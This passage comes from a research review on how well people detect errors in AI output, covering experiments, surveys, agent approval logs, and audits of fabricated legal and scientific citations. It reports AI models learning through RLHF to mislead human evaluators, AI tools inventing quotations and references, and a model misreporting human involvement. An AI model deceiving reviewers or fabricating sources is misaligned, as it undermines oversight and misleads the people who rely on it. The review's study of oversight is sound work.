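Participants in those experiments had to answer, but a cautious reviewer can also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer any question. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. The researchers chose questions that people find hard and that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

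In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Later experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Participants with money at stake earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. The share of wrong answers follows from the shares that were correct and declined:

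| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Wrong, no AI | Wrong, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, nothing at stake | 17% | 1% | 55% | 89% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 46% | 81% |
| 3, nothing at stake | 32% | 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| 4, nothing at stake | 35% | 1% | 38% | 92% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 34% | 79% |

Access to AI increased the share of wrong answers by 34 to 54 percentage points. In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and the effect was at least as large as when people had to ask for it.

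The money made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still lost money by following the AI. With money at stake, people with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

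Using the AI also led people to give wrong answers where they would have given correct ones. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it on a scale of 0 to 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure a detection rate. A participant who rejected the AI's answer could have declined to answer, answered correctly or made a different mistake, and the published shares don't separate cases where participants rejected the advice from cases where they never asked for it. Nearly all the AI's answers were wrong, so there is no false-alarm rate either. Most participants apparently didn't realise how unreliable the AI was.

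Following the AI in this design can't count as a sensible response to a reliable tool, but this also makes the results a poor guide to how people behave with a good assistant. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question when the researchers tested them, but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. People would probably say it even less often, but with a reliable assistant, answering would usually be the better choice.

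### Answers that look right

Reviewers often have to judge an answer without having tried the task. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge language models' answers to questions ranging from easy to very hard, on tasks including addition, anagrams and science. People accepted between about 10% and 40% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. The researchers found no level of difficulty low enough that either the models made no errors or people caught them. The models are now obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current assistants. The result for people is more likely to last, because a wrong answer to an easy question can still look plausible.

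Training can make wrong answers harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about a text or solutions to programming problems. They accepted wrong answers more often when the model had been through this training, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained model's wrong answers came with more convincing arguments and evidence, and its programs were harder to read and lacked the obvious faults that people test for.

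In this case people can miss more errors even if they check just as attentively. The size of the effect depends on how the model was trained and how long people have to check, so it can't be applied directly to a commercial assistant.

### Checking the work of an agent

AI agents give reviewers more to read, because the result depends on a long series of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its actions with explanations and screenshots. Each of the three experiments had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm and most with some experience of agents.

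In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and checked the results. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It got this wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts. In six of those, it couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log when it listed three items as added to the basket, although the basket held only two.

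The second experiment used finished tasks with known answers and tested three ways of summarising the log. Two of every three results were wrong. Participants caught 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart itself also led them to miss errors. Several who accepted a wrong result said that the agent's procedure seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the procedure clearly but can hide a mistake in one of the steps.

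For the third experiment, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Participants judged eight results, four with the new interface and four with a version of the original one. Half of the results were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each result. The published figures imply the following counts:

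| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time and prevented two false alarms, but it didn't help people catch more errors. It also made them more confident when they missed an error. The list was based on the claims in the agent's log, so a requirement could have a green tick even though the agent had not met it. With only 24 wrong results per interface, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in error detection. The 95% confidence interval for a detection rate of 13 out of 24 runs from about 33% to 74%.

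Participants often checked what was easiest to verify. They repeated the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere. A correct calculation gives little assurance if the agent started from the wrong price. Several participants said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday use, so the 54% may be too high for ordinary work.

### Experts with planted errors

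In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve experts with teaching experience to review an AI that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own scores.

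The researchers had replaced 34 of the AI's 120 scores (28%) with scores at least two points higher or lower. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. They later excluded eight of the 34 as invalid, leaving 26 planted errors. An expert counted as having caught an error if they rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

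By this measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 1.13 and a criterion (c) of 0.72. They caught 51% of scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, in which the AI's score was at the opposite end of the scale from the correct one.

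The quality of a teaching video is partly a matter of opinion, which limits how high the detection rate could be. The experts' first scores agreed only moderately. A single researcher set the reference scores after reading comments from the experts and the AI. But four other ways of setting them, based on the experts' first scores, hardly changed how well the experts' agreement ratings separated wrong scores from right ones.

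In other ways, the test was easier than ordinary review. The researchers kept only errors that someone could recognise from the video itself. One video also contained an accidental error that could not be recognised this way. Its narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in their first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI pointed out the mistake.

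The experts mostly kept their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of their scores where the AI was right and 21% where it showed a planted error. At least 79% of the scores in the planted-error cases were therefore unaffected by the error, even though the experts flagged only 44% of these errors. Because they had already committed to a score, they could keep an error out without noticing it, by leaving their score unchanged. A reviewer who sees only the AI's output has no earlier answer to keep, so any error they miss ends up in the result.

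### Error rates and detection rates compared

The experiments with a known share of wrong outputs can be put in order of that share:

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | What reviewers knew about the error rate | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 12 experts | 28% | Only that the AI could be wrong | 44% | 10% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | No rate given | At least 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 18% to 20% |
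| Shaw and Nave, 1,372 participants | About 50% | No rate given; one group had feedback | 20% to 28%, or 42% with pay and feedback | 7% to 33%, or 8% with pay and feedback |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third experiment, 12 participants | 50% | No rate given | 54% | 8% or 0%, depending on the interface |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second experiment, 12 participants | 67% | No rate given | 39% to 65% | 0% to 17% |
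| Marcoccia and colleagues, 3,132 participants | Almost 100% | No rate given | Not measured | None to reject |
| Goulas and colleagues, 1,339 teachers | 100% | No rate given | Measured as a distance from the fair mark | None to reject |

In every row, more than a quarter of the outputs were wrong, and none of the experiments in this section tested an error rate near 1%. The experiments therefore measure how well people judge an output that has a good chance of being wrong, but not whether people stay attentive through hundreds of correct outputs.

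The sessions were also too short to test it. Participants answered six or seven questions in the chatbot experiments and judged eight results in the last agent experiment. At a 1% error rate, only about one in 13 people who judge eight results would see an error.

The table can't show how detection changes as errors get rarer, because the tasks and participants differ from row to row. At an error rate of 50%, people caught 20% of the wrong answers in one experiment and 54% in another. Participants in the first were trying to solve a problem and could use the chatbot as a shortcut, while those in the second knew their job was to decide whether each result was correct and had minutes to search for evidence.

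Because the error rates in these experiments were high, the detection rates are probably higher than they would be with a good assistant. One reason is the prevalence effect, and another is that when errors are rare, a larger share of reviewers' objections are mistaken, which discourages them from objecting. In the video experiment, about 59% of the experts' objections were right, but with the same skill and a 2% error rate, only 8% would be.

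In the visual search experiment with targets in 50% or 10% of the displays, the criterion was about half a unit higher at the lower rate. If the same shift happened to the experts who scored videos, and their sensitivity stayed the same, their detection rate would fall from 44% to about 25% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. This is a rough calculation, and the true shift could be smaller or larger.

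Fewer errors would remain in the final result despite such a fall. If 28% of the scores were wrong and people caught 44% of the errors, about 16% of all scores would be uncaught errors. If 2% were wrong and people caught 25% of the errors, the share would be 1.5%. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters suggests that a better AI can also lower the quality of people's own work, which this calculation leaves out.

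Other features of the experiments push the estimates the other way. The reasoning problems had tempting wrong answers and the film questions asked about things few people remember, so participants often knew little that could help them check the AI's answer. Most also had little to lose from a mistake. An accountant who has the original accounts and signs the summary might catch more errors than these participants did, whatever the AI's error rate. The estimates are therefore most likely too high for experts doing routine checks of a reliable assistant.

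An experiment at a 1% error rate would take a lot of reviewer time. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 96 judgements of wrong outputs. At a 50% error rate, reviewers would have to check 192 outputs to reach that number, which takes under ten hours at three minutes each. At 1%, they would have to check 9,600, which takes 480 hours. Each reviewer would also have to check a long series of outputs. If a thousand people checked ten each, they would see enough errors between them but wouldn't have time to get used to a reliable assistant.

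## Surveys, usage records and cases of errors that got through

Evidence from ordinary use covers months of real work and errors that nobody planted, whereas experiments last minutes or hours and use errors the researchers chose. Surveys record what people say they do, software logs record what they click, and court decisions and published papers contain some of the errors that nobody caught in time. None of these sources counts both the errors people caught and the ones they missed, so none can give a detection rate.

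### What people say about their checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seventy percent of respondents said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers. A belief that AI makes no mistakes therefore probably doesn't explain why people miss them.

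Respondents also described in their own words whether, why and how they check what the AI produces. The 890 usable answers included:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Check at least sometimes | 669 | 75% |
| – including those who "always" check | 117 | 13% |
| – including those who simply said yes | 250 | 28% |
| Check rarely or not at all | 216 | 24% |
| – including those who simply said no | 164 | 18% |

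A quarter of respondents said they compare the output with other sources, such as search results or the pages that the AI cites.

The 75% probably overstates how much people check. The question came after several others about AI mistakes, which reminded respondents to be careful, and "yes" is the answer that sounds responsible. The figure also doesn't measure how many outputs each person checks or how thoroughly, since both someone who once looked up a date and someone who verifies every figure could have said yes.

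People's reports of their own AI use can be very inaccurate. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) cites a medical publisher's finding that 36% of its papers contained some AI-generated text, although only 9% of researchers disclosed this when asked. Reports about checking AI output could be inaccurate for the same reason, since there too one answer is more respectable than the other.

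### Checking what looks suspicious

In the same survey, 99 people (11%) said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Since respondents volunteered their reasons, others may do the same without mentioning it.

This habit saves time and catches errors that look odd, but it misses errors that look normal. Suppose a pile of 500 summaries contains ten wrong ones, of which four look odd and six look normal. A user who checks only the odd-looking summaries can catch at most four errors, however good each check is. The user will also feel that the method works, because the checks turn up errors and nothing draws attention to the other six.

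A better assistant could make the habit less effective. If the next version makes only five errors and one of them looks odd, the habit can catch at most 20% of errors, down from 40%, although the number missed still falls from six to four. Kelley and colleagues warn that users who wait for suspicious results may skip verification when the only errors are ones they can't spot.

Prior knowledge has a similar limit, since it helps users find errors only in subjects they know. One respondent sometimes skipped checks on familiar subjects, where they trusted themselves to recognise a mistake, and looked up everything else. This takes more time, but it directs the checking to outputs that the user can't judge by reading.

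### Trust and effort

Some respondents had checked at first and then stopped. One wrote that after using AI for a long time they had "become more trusting of its responses", and another hardly ever checked because the AI was "usually pretty accurate". As the rule of three shows, a run of good results is weak evidence of a low error rate. Kelley and colleagues quote such answers but don't count them, so we can't tell from the survey how many people stop checking.

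Other respondents gave practical reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks. Others said that checking defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time, and one admitted to laziness.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, links trust to effort more directly. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. According to Kelley and colleagues, the workers said they checked output against cited or independent sources, but that barriers such as a lack of time limited how critically they could think at work.

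The link between confidence and effort doesn't prove that trust makes people careless. Workers may trust the AI most on easy tasks, when it makes few errors and less scrutiny is sensible. The workers also rated their own effort, and nobody compared those ratings with the errors they let through.

Employers influence checking too. According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers neglected to check AI content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. In the models of paid reviewers, people likewise make less effort when they bear little of the loss from a missed error.

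### Approvals and interruptions

Software logs avoid the problem of flattering answers. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer. By default, it asked users to approve each action until August 2026, but they could switch to full auto-approve and could interrupt it at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

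| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new users, which they would be unlikely to do if they had simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that they have changed their method, which would mean that fewer approvals reflect better-targeted oversight. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

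The interruption rate alone can't confirm this, because the logs don't record how many turns needed an interruption. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks. If 10% of new users' turns and 30% of experienced users' turns needed an interruption, new users would catch half of the problems and experienced users fewer than a third, even if every interruption were justified.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions.

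The comparison may also mislead because people who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session. The most experienced users would then be more trusting even if nobody's trust had grown. In addition, every new user starts with manual approval by default, and some may have wanted less of it from the start.

The same analysis also shows less human involvement in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections,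 which may explain the drop in interventions.

### What an approval is worth

Experienced users approve fewer actions, but whether this matters depends on how many errors the approvals were stopping. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many users do so by reflex, which Anthropic elsewhere calls "approval fatigue".

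A high approval rate doesn't show whether users catch dangerous prompts. If 10 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all prompts. Users who approve 97% reject 30 prompts, which could include all 10 dangerous ones or none.

Users do scrutinise plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. A plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of error. But a single decision about a plan can affect dozens of later commands, so plans are a sensible place to concentrate attention.

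To find out what users were missing, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

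This test is closer to real conditions of rare error than the experiments on wrong AI outputs, in which more than a quarter of the outputs were wrong. For a tester who had already seen 50 ordinary prompts before the one dangerous command, fewer than 2% of prompts were dangerous. The decline within sessions fits both the prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement. But the testers who reached their 50th prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

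The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not harm their own projects, so developers might do better on their own code. Anthropic published the result to promote a product that replaces most manual approvals with automatic checks, and it did not report the testers' false-alarm rate. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% for an obviously dangerous command gives little reason to trust routine approvals to catch subtler errors.

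If the 5% figure holds in ordinary use, a user who switches to full auto-approve late in a session would let through all 100 out of 100 dangerous commands instead of 95. That is a much smaller loss of oversight than it looks in the logs. Users might gain time to watch the agent's overall progress and test the finished program, but the logs don't show how many errors they catch that way.

Interrupting an agent also helps only if the damage can be reversed. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions in the customer data as irreversible, so users could usually undo a mistake they noticed. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to test and review. In law or medicine, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it, and watching for visible trouble would catch fewer errors.

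### Invented citations in court filings

Court decisions show errors that got past the person who used the AI. In April 2025 the French lawyer and data analyst Damien Charlotin began collecting decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. The total was 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He also includes cases in which AI is only suspected to be the source (eDiscovery Today, 2025).

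The count leaves out most of the data needed to calculate a detection rate. Charlotin told Hiltzik (2025), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." Many people who are caught are also missing from the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that judges don't mention every false citation they spot, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the databases where Charlotin could easily find them. Lawyers who catch an invented case before filing leave no public record of the error.

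The number of cases per quarter is therefore the product of several quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × share the filer misses × share that a court catches and records

Robert reports that the count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, which would lower the second quantity. But the count would also fall if the errors became harder for courts to notice. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the same decline and the researcher's warning that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations.

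Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors from the database. In 53% of them the cited case didn't exist, which anyone can discover by looking it up. Another 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% attributed false quotations to a judge, and finding these errors requires reading the decision. If better tools eliminated all the invented cases, the remaining errors would be the ones that take the most work to find.

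LawDistrict also found that people without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the US cases. They often lack the knowledge to recognise a doubtful citation, so the database is weaker evidence about professional reviewers than its size suggests. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Nobody can turn his count into an error rate without knowing how many filings involve AI.

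### How one brief reached the judge

A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows how an error can survive even after somebody has noticed a problem. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how a lawyer in a personal injury case used Claude to write a brief. The brief passed through the following hands:

| Person | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
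| Law clerk | Reviewed the first draft | Caught fabricated quotations |
| Lawyer | Asked Claude to correct the errors | Received a new version |
| Lawyer | Filed the new version without reviewing it | Caught nothing |
| Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. | Reviewed the motion | Found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented |

The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer more suspicious of the whole draft. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in a document should expect about two more for every three they find. The lawyer instead assumed that no other errors remained.

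Asking Claude to make the corrections added no independent check. The seven quotations may have been in the first draft and escaped the clerk, or Claude may have introduced them while fixing the others. Either way, comparing each quotation with the decision cited for it would have exposed them, and the lawyer had access to the same decisions as the judge. Judge Edwards fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

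Opposing lawyers can also catch such errors, and have a strong reason to look for them. In 2025 music publishers suing Anthropic asked a judge to throw out an expert's testimony because Claude had got the title and authors of a cited paper wrong. Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, had missed the error before filing. According to Hiltzik, the firm called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication".

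### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers have no opposing side, but researchers can search a whole archive of them and compare the number of false references with the total, which they can't do for the court cases. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fabricated citations* for biomedical papers that appeared in the open archive PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases, and used AI to separate invented references from those that were only formatted differently.

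The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives the totals. Out of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 of 2.47 million papers, or about one in 880. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) shows how quickly the share of affected papers grew:

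| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

This is a tenfold increase in affected papers. Fabricated references rose more than twelvefold, to 56.9 per 10,000 papers.

Even at the 2026 rate, someone checking references by hand would rarely find a fake. The audited papers had about 39 references each, so a checker would go through roughly 7,000 references for every fabricated one. At a minute each, that takes more than 110 hours. The fakes are also hard to spot by appearance, because they fit the paper's topic, follow the correct format and name real researchers. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that 2,564 of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references. A reader who checked a few references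 in such a paper would probably find them all genuine.

The audit doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. Practical Neurology lists other possible causes, including paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct. It also notes that Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed, and that they left out references without a PubMed identifier. So the true number of fabricated references is probably higher.

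*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), another audit, gives a much larger figure. It covers 111 million references in PubMed Central and three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the smaller is a count of individual references in biomedical papers and the larger is an estimate that includes preprints. But the size of the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on where researchers look and what they count.

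Neither audit shows how many fabricated references authors and reviewers removed before publication. If they had caught half of the affected papers, the published rate of one in 277 would correspond to about one in 139 manuscripts, and if they had caught 90%, to about one in 28. The published rate includes only the errors that got through, so careful and careless review could both have produced it.

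Topaz regularly used an AI tool to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers, and it inserted a reference to a study that didn't exist. He had asked only for polishing, so he had no particular reason to look for a new source. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference passed several layers of peer review before one editor noticed it. Because the editor caught it before publication, an audit like his would not have counted it.

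At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. They had retracted or corrected the others, but Rock-Torcivia reports that none of those retractions or corrections addressed the fake references. The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and doctors' guidelines often draw on reviews.

### Where the evidence agrees

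All three kinds of evidence suggest that people check less closely once using the AI has become routine. Survey respondents report doing so, and experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one. Topaz had been using his AI tool routinely when it invented a reference, which got past him despite his expertise in AI. The pattern in the logs alone could reflect either growing trust or a change in who uses the agent, but a change in users can't explain why survey respondents describe changes in their own habits.

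The surveys and the cases also indicate that errors get through when they don't look suspicious. People say they check what looks suspicious, and invented references look like genuine ones. Even something that looks suspicious can get through, since most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

Surveys, usage records and error cases all suggest that the presence of a person is a poor measure of oversight. A survey respondent who reports checking outputs may check only a few, a recorded click on "approve" may follow a careful reading or none, and several reviewers can let the same false reference through. This evidence is consistent with the low detection rates in experiments, but it can't establish how low the rates are in ordinary work.

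The evidence is divided on whether finished work is getting worse. Recorded court cases fell during 2026, while fabricated references in biomedical papers were still rising early that year. Publication delays may explain part of the difference, since papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models invented almost no sources or none at all. Topaz cautioned that fabricated references have increased anyway, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

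## Trials of ways to help people catch errors

Topaz's false reference got past several peer reviewers, so adding another person to a review doesn't guarantee that fewer errors get through. Employers and developers can also try to help existing reviewers by warning them about errors, making them decide before seeing the AI's answer, giving them evidence, marking doubtful passages or planting errors to keep them alert. They can also add an AI reviewer or audit a random sample.

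A higher detection rate can simply mean that reviewers have become more suspicious, so a trial also has to measure false alarms.

### Warnings

Warnings about AI errors are meant to make people expect mistakes and so check each output more carefully. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants played a clinician who diagnosed an invented disease from 60 tissue images, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled each image as positive or negative and got ten wrong.

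| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Wrong labels they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about errors | 71% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 80% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 87% |
| 2 (198 people) | Nothing about errors | About 70% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 83% |
| 3 (243 people, a third of them without AI) | Nothing about errors | 65% |
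| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 68% |

Participants rejected only 1% to 2% of the correct labels, with or without a warning, so the warnings did not produce many false alarms. But the benefit was not reliable. When experiment 3 repeated the warning from experiment 2, the gap between the warned and unwarned groups shrank from about 13 percentage points to 3, small enough that it could be due to chance. People who worked without the AI classified 96% of the same images correctly, so both groups with the AI did much worse than they could have done alone.

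Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. But the difference between the groups given these two messages in experiment 1 (87% and 80%) was not statistically significant, and earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference between the two wordings.

The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. Participants in experiment 3 then classified more images without the AI. On the kind of image the AI had mislabelled, the unwarned group made errors in 24% of cases and the warned group in 15%, compared with 6% for people who had never used the AI. Some participants had apparently learned a wrong rule from the AI's wrong labels, and the warning seems to have weakened this effect.

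In experiment 1, the group that estimated the error rate most accurately also accepted the most wrong labels. This group, which had read nothing about errors, estimated the rate at 22%, while the other two groups estimated 27% and 35%. The true rate was 17%.

These errors were also easier to catch than most, because the AI always erred on the same kind of image and participants could check any label by looking at the cells. A reviewer who sees only a fluent summary has no such evidence, even after a warning. Longer instruction may not help much either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the physicians whom Qazi and colleagues tested with wrong recommendations had received 20 hours of training in AI literacy, and the errors still lowered their accuracy.

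### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who have already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's and look again where the two differ. Asking people to answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts them so that they think before they accept a suggestion.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing its suggestion, clicked a button to see it or waited 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The results for choosing the ingredient to replace were:

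| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | none | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the detection rate from 36% to 52%, and the additional rejections led to right answers. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases with forcing and 72% without it.

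This matters more when errors are rare. If both effects stayed the same and the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy from about 71% to 66%, because participants would miss many right suggestions and avoid few wrong ones. This loss is estimated from rounded averages and may be due to chance, but a trial with frequent errors could easily make forcing look better than it would be with an assistant that is rarely wrong.

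None of the three forcing designs was significantly better than the others, so the trial doesn't show that deciding first works better than a pause. A 30-second wait would add more than four hours to a review of 500 summaries. The designs mainly helped people who said they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

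Later evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

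According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The group given those questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the group given the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high with the questions about assumptions as with no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most faulty drafts.

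These prompts made people think about the AI's plan but did not give them an answer of their own to compare with it. The experts who scored teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores did have one, and it protected their results even from errors they didn't flag. Deciding first takes little time if the answer is a number or a diagnosis. If the output is a whole report, the reviewer would have to write one first and would lose most of the time the assistant saves. Even for diagnosis, forcing doesn't always work. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce medical students' errors.

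### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help a reviewer notice faulty reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

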